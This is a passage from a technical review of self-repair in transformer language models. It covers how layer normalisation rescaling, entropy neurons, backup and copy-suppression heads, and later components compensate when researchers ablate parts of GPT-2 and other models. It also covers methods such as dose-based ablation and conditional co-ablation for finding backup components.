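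Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the compensation they observed when three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true. In half of their 12 comparisons, rescaling would have opposed the observed change. This does not contradict the 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues moved one or two neurons' activations towards, and sometimes beyond, their values on an opposite statement. The replacement is itself a strong signal, so the residual stream need not shrink, and in several cases it grew. The 4.5% is also a share of the change in a later neuron's contribution, while the 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend controlling for scale in experiments that delete an output.

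### Models without layer normalisation

Another way to find out what the division does is to build a model without it, as Heimersheim did with GPT-2 small. The normalisation scale varies little between prompts, so it seemed possible to replace each scale with a constant average. The exceptions are the first token and the end-of-text marker, where the scale is much larger.

Replacing all the scales at once broke the model beyond repair. Heimersheim then replaced them one by one, training the model briefly after each step. He started with the normalisations before the MLP layers, then did those before the attention layers, and finally the last one. The first token and the end-of-text marker had their own constants until near the end of the process, which took around 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with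 2.966 for a copy that had similar training but kept its normalisation. On a second collection of text the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. It adds a training loss term that keeps the scale similar across token positions. The table gives the paper's losses on web text after the same number of training steps.

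| Model | With normalisation | Without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Further training did not close the gap. The largest model also failed badly on a few sequences from a more varied collection, which contains tokens missing from the web text it was trained on. Its mean loss on that collection was 130, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

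Baroni and colleagues used these models to check direct logit attribution, which calculates direct effects at the original run's scale. They compared it with subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the scale. In the example with a logit of 15, the first method gives 0.50 and the second 0.21. Across the attention heads of the original GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two methods was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The gap was zero in the model without normalisation, because the divisor there is constant.

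They call the 49% an error, which makes sense if the aim is to predict how the logit changes when the head's output is removed. It makes less sense if the aim is to describe what the head itself writes, because the gap comes from the rescaling of everything else. Subtracting the whole output also replaces it with zero, so the gap might be smaller if the output were replaced with an average or resampled value.

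Removing layer normalisation did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to approximate activation patching, on the IOI task. Its errors there must therefore come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the network.

The new models also differ internally from the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's residual stream reaches about 3,600 with normalisation but stays between 300 and 500 without it. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in a new model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original, and Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings carry over.

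Heimersheim concluded from the small increase in loss that treating the scales as constant probably does not hide important behaviour. That is reasonable for average performance, but the later work found that GPT-2 medium became overconfident without normalisation. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

### Neurons that act through the scale

Part of the explanation is a group of neurons in the last MLP layer, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls entropy neurons. In that study, increasing the activation of one of these neurons greatly increased the normalisation scale and made the model less certain, but left the ranking of the tokens mostly unchanged. The neuron has large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the tokens' relative scores, much like the component (3, 0) in the earlier example.

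Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how this is possible in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in it to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. This lengthens the residual vector, which increases the divisor in layer normalisation and brings the logits closer together.

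To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activations of single neurons with their averages on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss once with the final scale free to change and once with it fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases holding the scale fixed left only a small fraction of the effect. A researcher who always held the scale fixed would conclude that these neurons do almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

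The neurons seem to have a real function. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, GPT-2 small became much more confident in its predictions the second time. Holding one entropy neuron at its average from the first occurrence lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Disabling the induction heads, which detect such repeats, reduced the neuron's activation. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

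Other evidence suggests that this account is incomplete. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports cases in which increasing an entropy neuron's activation made the model more certain. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters changed whether the models relied on information in the prompt or on stored knowledge. If ablation changes a model's top answer, the final rescaling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it leaves the order of the tokens almost unchanged.

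Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium, both in the original model and in a version without layer normalisation. The ablation changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. They doubt that losing the effect of these neurons explains all of the second model's overconfidence, since its attention and MLP layers also have to process more variable inputs.

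### Freezing the scale and comparing the runs

Freezing the scale means running the intact model on a prompt, saving its normalisation scales, and dividing by those saved scales when repeating the run with an ablation. Each saved scale belongs to that prompt and token position, so without an ablation the model behaves exactly as before. Heimersheim's constants, by contrast, broke the model until it was retrained. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the scale or avoiding zero ablation. Some methods that involve no ablation make the same simplification. For example, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) treats layer normalisation as linear when tracing information through a small transformer trained on the board game Othello.

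Freezing the layer normalisation scale is useful for studying what a component writes and whether later components respond to its absence. An ordinary run, in which the model rescales as it normally would, is better for studying how the model would behave without the component. An ordinary run is also necessary when the component might act through the scale, as entropy neurons do. In circuits found by pruning, most of the model is missing, and the rescaling may be part of what makes the circuit work.

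Freezing the scale can also put the network in an unnatural state. Before γ and β are applied, normalisation gives every layer an input of almost the same length. If an ablation shortens the residual stream by 5% and the scale stays frozen, the next layer receives an input 5% shorter than usual. This does little harm at the final normalisation, because only the linear unembedding follows, but earlier in the network it could change how later heads and neurons behave.

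Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. They deleted a few exceptionally large entries from the residual stream of models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. After the deletion, freezing the layer normalisation scale raised a 340-million-parameter model's average score from 4.49% to 15.23%, but lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's from 28.91% to 22.27%. Freezing the scale can therefore either reduce or increase the measured damage.

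It is safest to run the ablation twice, once with the layer normalisation scale frozen and once with it recomputed, and compare the results. The invented examples below all start from a logit of 15, and the frozen runs fix only the scale of the final layer normalisation.

| Change in direct effect | Change in logit, ordinary run | Change in logit, scale frozen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
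| −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | Nothing makes up for the loss |
| −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.50 | Rescaling hides more than half of the loss |
| −0.50 | −0.21 | −0.21 | Later components make up for more than half of the loss |
| −0.05 | +0.40 | −0.05 | The component acts mainly by increasing the scale |

These explanations are likely but not certain, because separate effects can cancel out. In the first case, for instance, a later component that makes things worse could offset the rescaling.

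Freezing the final scale first makes sense because it isolates the rescaling of the output. Freezing the earlier scales as well then shows whether later components were responding to the size of their input. Gong and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they searched GPT-2 small for heads that become important once the name movers are removed. With the normalisation frozen, the search distinguished the known backup heads from other heads better, with an AUROC of 0.983 instead of 0.941. The backup heads also kept 81% of their growth in importance, so most of that growth did not depend on rescaling.

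A large difference between the runs shows that an effect passes through the scale, but not whether the model uses that effect on ordinary inputs. Rushing and Nanda regard the rescaling after a head's removal as a side effect of the ablation, whereas the evidence on entropy neurons suggests a learned mechanism. To decide between these explanations, a researcher can check whether the component writes mainly along directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, and whether its activation changes when the model's confidence needs adjusting. Replacing the activation with its average is better here than replacing it with zero, because the question is about what varies with the input.

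## Measuring how later components make up for a removal

Rescaling is only one reason why removing a component can cost less than its direct effect. Later heads and MLP layers also receive a changed input, and their new outputs may replace part of what is missing. Rushing and Nanda measure the combined result, which they call self-repair:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

As before, Δlogit is the change in the correct answer's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablating it reduces that effect to zero but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

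Self-repair can also be negative. In the invented model where head B amplified head A's signal, removing A's direct effect of 2.0 lowered the logit by 2.8, so the self-repair is −0.8. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. For a head that lowers the right answer's logit, a negative value instead means that the model has compensated for the removal. If the head's direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the model has again offset 60% of the expected change.

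Rushing and Nanda split the total by its source:

self-repair = Σ ΔDE of later heads + Σ ΔDE of later MLP layers + effect of normalisation

The last term is what remains after subtracting the two sums from the total. If later heads gain 0.10 and later MLP layers gain 0.12, normalisation accounts for the other 0.08 of the 0.30. The split shows which direct effects changed, but not why. For example, an MLP layer may be responding to a head that has also changed. The measure is also of little use for components that mainly pass information to later ones, because their direct effect is close to zero and removing them leaves little direct effect to repair.

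### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case was the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found that, in the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the subject's first mention, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The name "backup" therefore describes how the heads respond to the removal, which need not be their main function.

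Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout had led GPT-2 to learn substitutes. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

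Their experiment used 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at the last token with its output on other prompts, and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

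In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few components after them. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention compensated more, but when they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that had stopped lowering the logit.

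They use a small model to show that these responses are different mechanisms. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is a component that equals the input u, and f is a later component that reads x. If u is 2, there are at least two ways in which removing x can leave the output unchanged:

| Later component | Intact model | After removing x |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f always equals −x | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
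| Backup: f is 0 while x is present and equals u otherwise | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In both cases x has a direct effect of 2, a total effect of 0 and a self-repair of 2, even though x supplies the whole output in the backup case and contributes nothing to it in the erasure case.

### A head that suppresses copied words

The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit are a partial form of erasure. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the stronger of them, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10), does on ordinary text. It lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict when that word has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes the correct "war" more likely.

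To check how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and measured how far the model's predictions moved. This shift was 23.1% as large as the one from ablating the head's whole direct effect, so by this measure copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any component having to detect damage. When the name movers are missing, the model no longer predicts the indirect object's name as strongly, so there is less for the negative heads to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later component's share of the self-repair as

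share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where x is a component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, y is its contribution afterwards, and the sum covers all components after the name movers. If a negative head goes from −1.2 to −0.4 and the backup heads together go from 0.1 to 1.3, the negative head's share is 0.8 / 2.0, or 40%. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads' actual share was 39%.

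Most of the rest came from backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the backup heads copy the name more and the negative heads suppress it less.

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues changed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit, and most backup heads barely responded. The signal must be in another part of the output, which they did not identify.

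### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences cover narrow tasks, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time, in models from several families, on text from the large and varied Pile dataset. Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, self-repair made up for some of the loss, but rarely all of it.

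Self-repair was also very uneven. After the same head in Pythia-410M was removed, the model made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where removing a helpful head therefore improved the prediction. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

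Rushing and Nanda found one recurring mechanism, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x. With x = 1.0, the two together add 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron's contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by 0.3 while the head's direct effect falls by 1.0, so the self-repair is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. The neuron multiplies its input by −0.7 both before and after the ablation.

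A backup neuron whose contribution to the right answer's logit goes from 0 to 0.7 shows the same change as a neuron that was already lowering that logit and now lowers it by 0.7 less, so the researcher has to look at what the neuron contributed before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda did this for a head in Pythia-160M that is followed by only one MLP layer. They selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most, and on each they examined the neuron responsible for the largest share of the compensation. In most cases the neuron had been lowering the right answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised it.

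A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, on more than 40% of the selected tokens a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out, so anti-erasure by a few neurons does not fully explain the layer's response.

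### Treating an ablation as a dose

Deleting a component gives only two measurements, one with its signal and one without. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is too few to distinguish a later component that switches on when the signal is lost from one that responds in proportion to the loss, so they vary the signal gradually.

In their true-or-false task, which they gave to four models, each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

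λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two verdicts, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 2.5 and Δ is −3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × 2.5 / (−3), or −1.67, which more than inverts the signal. For the false statement, Δ is +3, and setting the activation to zero gives a dose of +1.67.

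| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.67 | +1.67 |
| Average of the pair, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a true statement, 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement, 1 | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing the neuron removes the difference between the two statements, but it also makes both look more false than an actual false statement does. Resampling from a balanced set of statements leaves the signal intact about half the time and inverts it the other half. Replacing the neuron's value with an average is neutral overall, but not for every pair. When a neuron's two values are close together, Δ is small, so an average slightly off the midpoint becomes a large dose. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues observed had a size of 5.1.

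They then measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. These parts were single neurons, or directions within the output of a head or an MLP layer. A direction's contribution E is how much the model's preference for the right verdict drops when the direction's activation takes its value from the partner prompt, with the core at the same dose in both runs. For doses between −1 and 1, the results were close to a straight line:

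E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at a neutral dose and γ is the slope. A direction with a positive slope passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight. A counterweight with an own value of 0.3 and a γ of −0.8 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.3 when the core is neutral and 1.1 when the core is inverted.

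Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. This rules out a sharp switch for most directions, though other smooth curves might fit just as well. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, so the straight line does not apply to the zero ablation in the example. The proportion of counterweights is specific to this sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights raise or lower words related to truth.

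They repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, treating two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads of the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them, including five backup name movers, followed the law as counterweights. The copy suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other heads hardly responded. The last head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response, but the curve became straight when they also controlled head 10.7, through which it receives much of the signal.

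The count of seven passing heads depends on the analysis. All ten heads passed when Ahmad and colleagues used a different convention for the reference values. When they left the intact run out of the fit, two of the seven failed, and one head that the core cannot influence passed.

The weights give some indication of a slope's size before any experiment. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes aligns with the directions each later component reads. The rank correlation between this alignment and the slope's size was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model. The alignment cannot predict the slope's exact value or whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it ignores signals that travel through attention patterns. It also predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it may reflect the component's general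 importance as much as a specific connection to the core.

### Why compensation occurs

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. There are at least three other explanations, and in their simplest forms they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Later component in the intact model | As the removed signal weakens |
|---|---|---|
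| Recruited backup | Contributes little | Stays the same at first, then takes over |
| Released opposition | Works against the removed component | Opposes it less and less |
| Repeated refinement of a guess | Does what earlier layers have left undone | Does more, because more is left to do |
| Side effect of an unnatural state | Has an unrelated function | Changes in ways that depend on the replacement value |

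Some apparent compensation may occur because later components no longer have the removed component's output to oppose. The evidence for this is good where the opposition is visible before any ablation, as it is for copy suppression and for many of Rushing and Nanda's neurons. Head 10.7, which performs copy suppression in GPT-2 small, also makes the model less overconfident, so training would favour it even if it played no part in repair.

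The backup name movers fit less well. A component can have a negative slope without working against the answer in the intact model. A head with an own contribution of 0.13 and a slope of −0.13 contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.13 at a dose of 0, as one would expect of a backup. The straight line shows only that such heads respond gradually. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components may be unresponsive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

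Opposition between layers is common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write into the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two thirds of the model tended to write partly against the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The opposition was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

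When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition to it changed almost in proportion. When they scaled the output to zero, some layers wrote in the direction of the missing output. The loss of opposition cannot fully explain this, because it would only raise the similarity between the later layer's output and the missing output to zero. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's whole output is an extreme intervention.

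This opposition cannot be the general cause of self-repair. It is absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, and it is strongest in layers earlier than those where Rushing and Nanda found most self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues also measured overall directions in the residual stream, which may have little effect on the logit of the right answer.

If backups are real, it is puzzling that training produces them, because no component is ever missing in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour models that can cope without it. Nobody has tested this. A model may also become robust without being trained on damage. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, and the models could still often continue sequences with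 corrupted entries, though recovering from a damaged input is not the same as recovering from an ablation.

Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis would explain backups without assuming that they exist to replace failed components. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, which each layer refines. Several heads can move names. The first to detect that a name is needed moves it and leaves a signal that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, the name is still needed, so a later head moves it.

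Some of their observations support this. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed. They also start to do so on IOI sentences when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added one head's output to that head's own input, and its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount they added, as would be expected if the head did less when its task was already done. But other heads responded by increasing their direct effect. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have substitutes, so refinement can describe only some of what a model does.

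Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after finding that part of the effect was rescaling. Other apparent repairs may also be accidental, though two findings limit how far this explanation extends. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads in GPT-2 small for those most similar to the name movers in depth, the damage their removal does to the task and how far it shifts the model's output. Removing the 16 closest matches did not trigger the backup heads, so these heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to disruption in general. Ahmad and colleagues found compensation at doses between −1 and 1, so it does not require extreme activations, although even a moderate value can conflict with the rest of the residual stream.

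More than one of these explanations can be true at once. In the IOI circuit, released opposition accounts well for the negative heads, while the backup heads could be either spare parts or later steps of a repeated process. Gong and colleagues' control does not distinguish between these two accounts of the backup heads, because both predict a response to the name movers in particular. Recording whether and when the backup heads also move names on ordinary text would be more informative than further deletions on IOI sentences.

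### What importance means when the loss is made up

A component can have a large direct effect but a total effect of zero if the rest of the model fully compensates for its removal. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on the mechanism and on what the researcher wants to know.

In McGrath and colleagues' backup example, x produces the output in the intact model. An explanation of how the model normally works has to include x, even though the model could produce the output without it. In the erasure example, x writes a large contribution that the next component removes. An explanation that said x produces the answer would be wrong, although a full description of the computation would still include both components. Someone who only wants to disable a behaviour can rely on the total effect in both cases, because it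 correctly predicts that removing x will not be enough.

Partial self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large reduction in their measured effect rarely hides them. Self-repair is more likely to hide borderline components, and components in narrow tasks such as IOI, where the compensation is nearly complete. A researcher should therefore report a component's direct and total effects, and what the main compensating components contributed before and after the ablation.

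When those contributions are hard to interpret, removing the component and its suspected substitute together can help. In the erasure example the output stays at 0, but in the backup example it falls from 2 to 0.

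## Finding backup components by removing several parts together

When either of two components can produce an answer alone, removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Suppose a model's logit difference is 2.0, and heads A and B can each supply all of it. Removing either head leaves 2.0, but removing both leaves 0.

### Interaction effects

The interaction effect is the part of the joint damage that the separate effects do not add up to:

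interaction(A, B) = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

Damage means the fall in the logit difference. For the two redundant heads, the interaction is 2.0 − 0 − 0 = 2.0. If the answer needs both heads, removing either one causes the full damage, and the interaction is 2.0 − 2.0 − 2.0 = −2.0. If the heads contribute 1.2 and 0.8 independently, the interaction is 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates.

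| Gate | Damage from noising A, B, both | Interaction | Recovery from denoising A, B | Method that finds both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 0, 2.0 | +2.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | Denoising |
| AND | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | −2.0 | 0, 0 | Noising |
| ADDER | 1.2, 0.8, 2.0 | 0 | 1.2, 0.8 | Either |

The first two rows give numbers for the AND and OR circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda. Real components often fall between these types. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ablated early MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is 0.216, so the two layers are partly redundant. MLP 0 and MLP 1 had an interaction of −0.286, as one would expect if MLP 1 relies on MLP 0.

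### Combining noising and denoising

Most automatic searches for circuits use noising, so they tend to miss part of every OR gate. A search that removes components one by one, starting with A, will discard A because nothing changes, and then keep B because B is now essential. If it started with B, it would keep A instead. Chen and colleagues also show that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one input of each OR gate, so a search that rewards small, faithful circuits also rewards discarding the backups.

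One proposed method runs a search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. A test of this method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small removed one or two connections into the same component. For supposed AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For supposed OR gates, removing one did little damage. For supposed ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

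The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will appear only there and be mistaken for parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit was more complete. But it was no more faithful, which they concede makes its advantage hard to demonstrate directly.

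### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of components would find all redundancy, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional component. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting with a known set of components, which they call the primary set, and looking for others that become important once that set is removed. They call this method conditional co-ablation.

In GPT-2 small, the primary set is the three name movers of the IOI circuit. The loss in the logit difference, which is normally 2.57, becomes large only when both the name movers and the backup heads are gone:

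| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together causes 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing either group alone doesn't reveal this, because the effects within each group roughly add up. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or 0.72.

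The method finds such heads without knowing in advance which ones they are:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and save the logits at the last token.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how every logit changes.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, ablate each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
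5. Convert each set of changes to a single size, subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result, which is called their growth.

For one prompt, the size of a change is

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Subtracting v̄ is necessary because adding the same number to every logit does not alter the model's predictions.

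Suppose only two words are possible and each has a probability of 0.5. Removing a candidate head from the intact model changes one word's logit by 0.2, so E is 0.01. Removing it when the primary set has already been removed changes that logit by 1.0, so E is 0.25 and the growth is 0.24. A head that matters equally before and after the primary set is removed has zero growth, however important it is. E measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so a head that becomes more harmful also ranks highly.

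### Why measurements on the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove with a small example that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Let the output be

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. A second component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model the output is 1, and removing either b or n leaves it at 1. The gradient is also zero for both, since b is multiplied by 1 − q. Once the primary set is gone, the output equals b, so removing b changes it from 1 to 0 while removing n still does nothing.

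The proof covers scores based on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Other measurements on the intact model can still identify backups. In GPT-2 small, the known backup heads attend to the indirect object much more than other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone gives an AUROC of 0.96. However, this method requires knowing in advance what the backups should attend to. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers doesn't require this knowledge and gives an AUROC of 0.93.

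### How well the search works on the IOI circuit

Conditional co-ablation distinguished the eight known backup heads from the other 133 candidates with an AUROC of 0.941. The best attribution method applied to the intact model, a gradient method designed to reduce distortions from self-repair, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting their original effect, gave 0.758. Applying the same subtraction to the gradient method raised its AUROC to 0.938, so the subtraction matters more than the particular measure.

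The result is weaker at the top of the ranking, where only four of the first eight heads are known backups. Some of the others may also take part in the repair. After the removal, the direct contribution of the eight known backups to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the remaining heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. The known backups therefore account for only about half of the increase, and the weakening of the negative name movers would explain part of the rest.

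The labels also favour methods that compare the model before and after a removal, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of labels from the intact model alone, choosing five heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little. Growth identified these heads with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were already on the original list, so the check is only partly independent.

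Two controls suggest that the search detects more than damage. With matched sets of three other heads as the primary set, the average AUROC for the backup heads was 0.40, worse than guessing. Freezing the normalisation scale made the search more accurate and lowered the average growth of the other heads from about zero to −0.030.

To test whether the selected heads carry out the repair, they removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. This shows that the selected heads' response matters, but the test is a poor way to choose between rankings, because the drop was 1.97 for the eight heads whose output sizes varied most closely with those of the name movers, although only three of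 them were known backups.

Incompleteness here is the gap between the model's loss and the circuit's loss when the name movers are removed. This covers only one removed set, whereas the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues covers every subset of the circuit. Adding the top eight heads made the circuit respond more like the full model, reducing the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but found only one known backup. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the right heads have been added.

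Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers together with the top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close, but the two logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 for eight randomly chosen heads. The predictions over the whole vocabulary matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the random heads.

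### Results beyond the known backups

GPT-2 small is the only model with a documented set of backup heads, so tests in other models are less direct. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads from the IOI circuit in turn, using three prompt formats for each. They compared each remaining head's growth with the further loss from holding that head at the output it had in the intact model. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

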